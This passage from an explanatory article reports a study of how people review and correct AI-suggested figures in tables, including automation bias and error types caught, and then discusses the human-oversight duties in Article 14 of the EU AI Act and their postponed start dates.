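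People who had to enter a figure made fewer corrections. They accepted more wrong suggestions, which the abstract presents as a harmful shortcut, but they also rejected fewer right ones. Their raw accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, although the difference disappeared when the team adjusted for participants' characteristics and time spent. Having to look for the right figure may have shown some people that the suggestion was correct.

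The suggestions were wrong in four of the seven tables that counted towards these results. With a more accurate AI, the reduction in unnecessary corrections would matter more, so the same requirement could be a clear improvement. The team's finding that people sceptical of AI were more accurate may also not apply to a system that is usually right, because scepticism is especially useful when most suggestions are wrong.

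A bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants had no meaningful effect. Some errors were too difficult for people to recognise, and extra effort is unlikely to help someone who doesn't know what to look for. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules to spot.

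Beck and colleagues propose having one group judge the AI's suggestions and another correct the ones the first group rejects. Marking a suggestion as wrong would then take no more work than accepting it. They didn't test this arrangement, which would require more staff and might lead to more unnecessary rejections.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act will soon require providers to design high-risk AI systems, including with suitable interface tools, so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a possible tendency to rely on an output automatically or too much.

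The duty doesn't apply yet. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, including credit scoring, hiring and some uses by police and courts. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, the rules begin on 2 August 2028.

Article 14 doesn't prescribe a display or set a maximum rate of over-reliance, so a provider might try to meet the requirement on automation bias with training or a printed warning. The Loomis experiments suggest that such a warning could make officials less confident without changing their decisions. A provider that wanted stronger evidence could test its interface with the officials who will use it, and count their correct decisions both when the output is right and when it is wrong.

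How freely people can disregard an output also depends on the surrounding procedure. If an official can accept a score with one click but has to write a justification to reject it, the extra work gives them a reason to accept it, even though the system formally allows them to override it.
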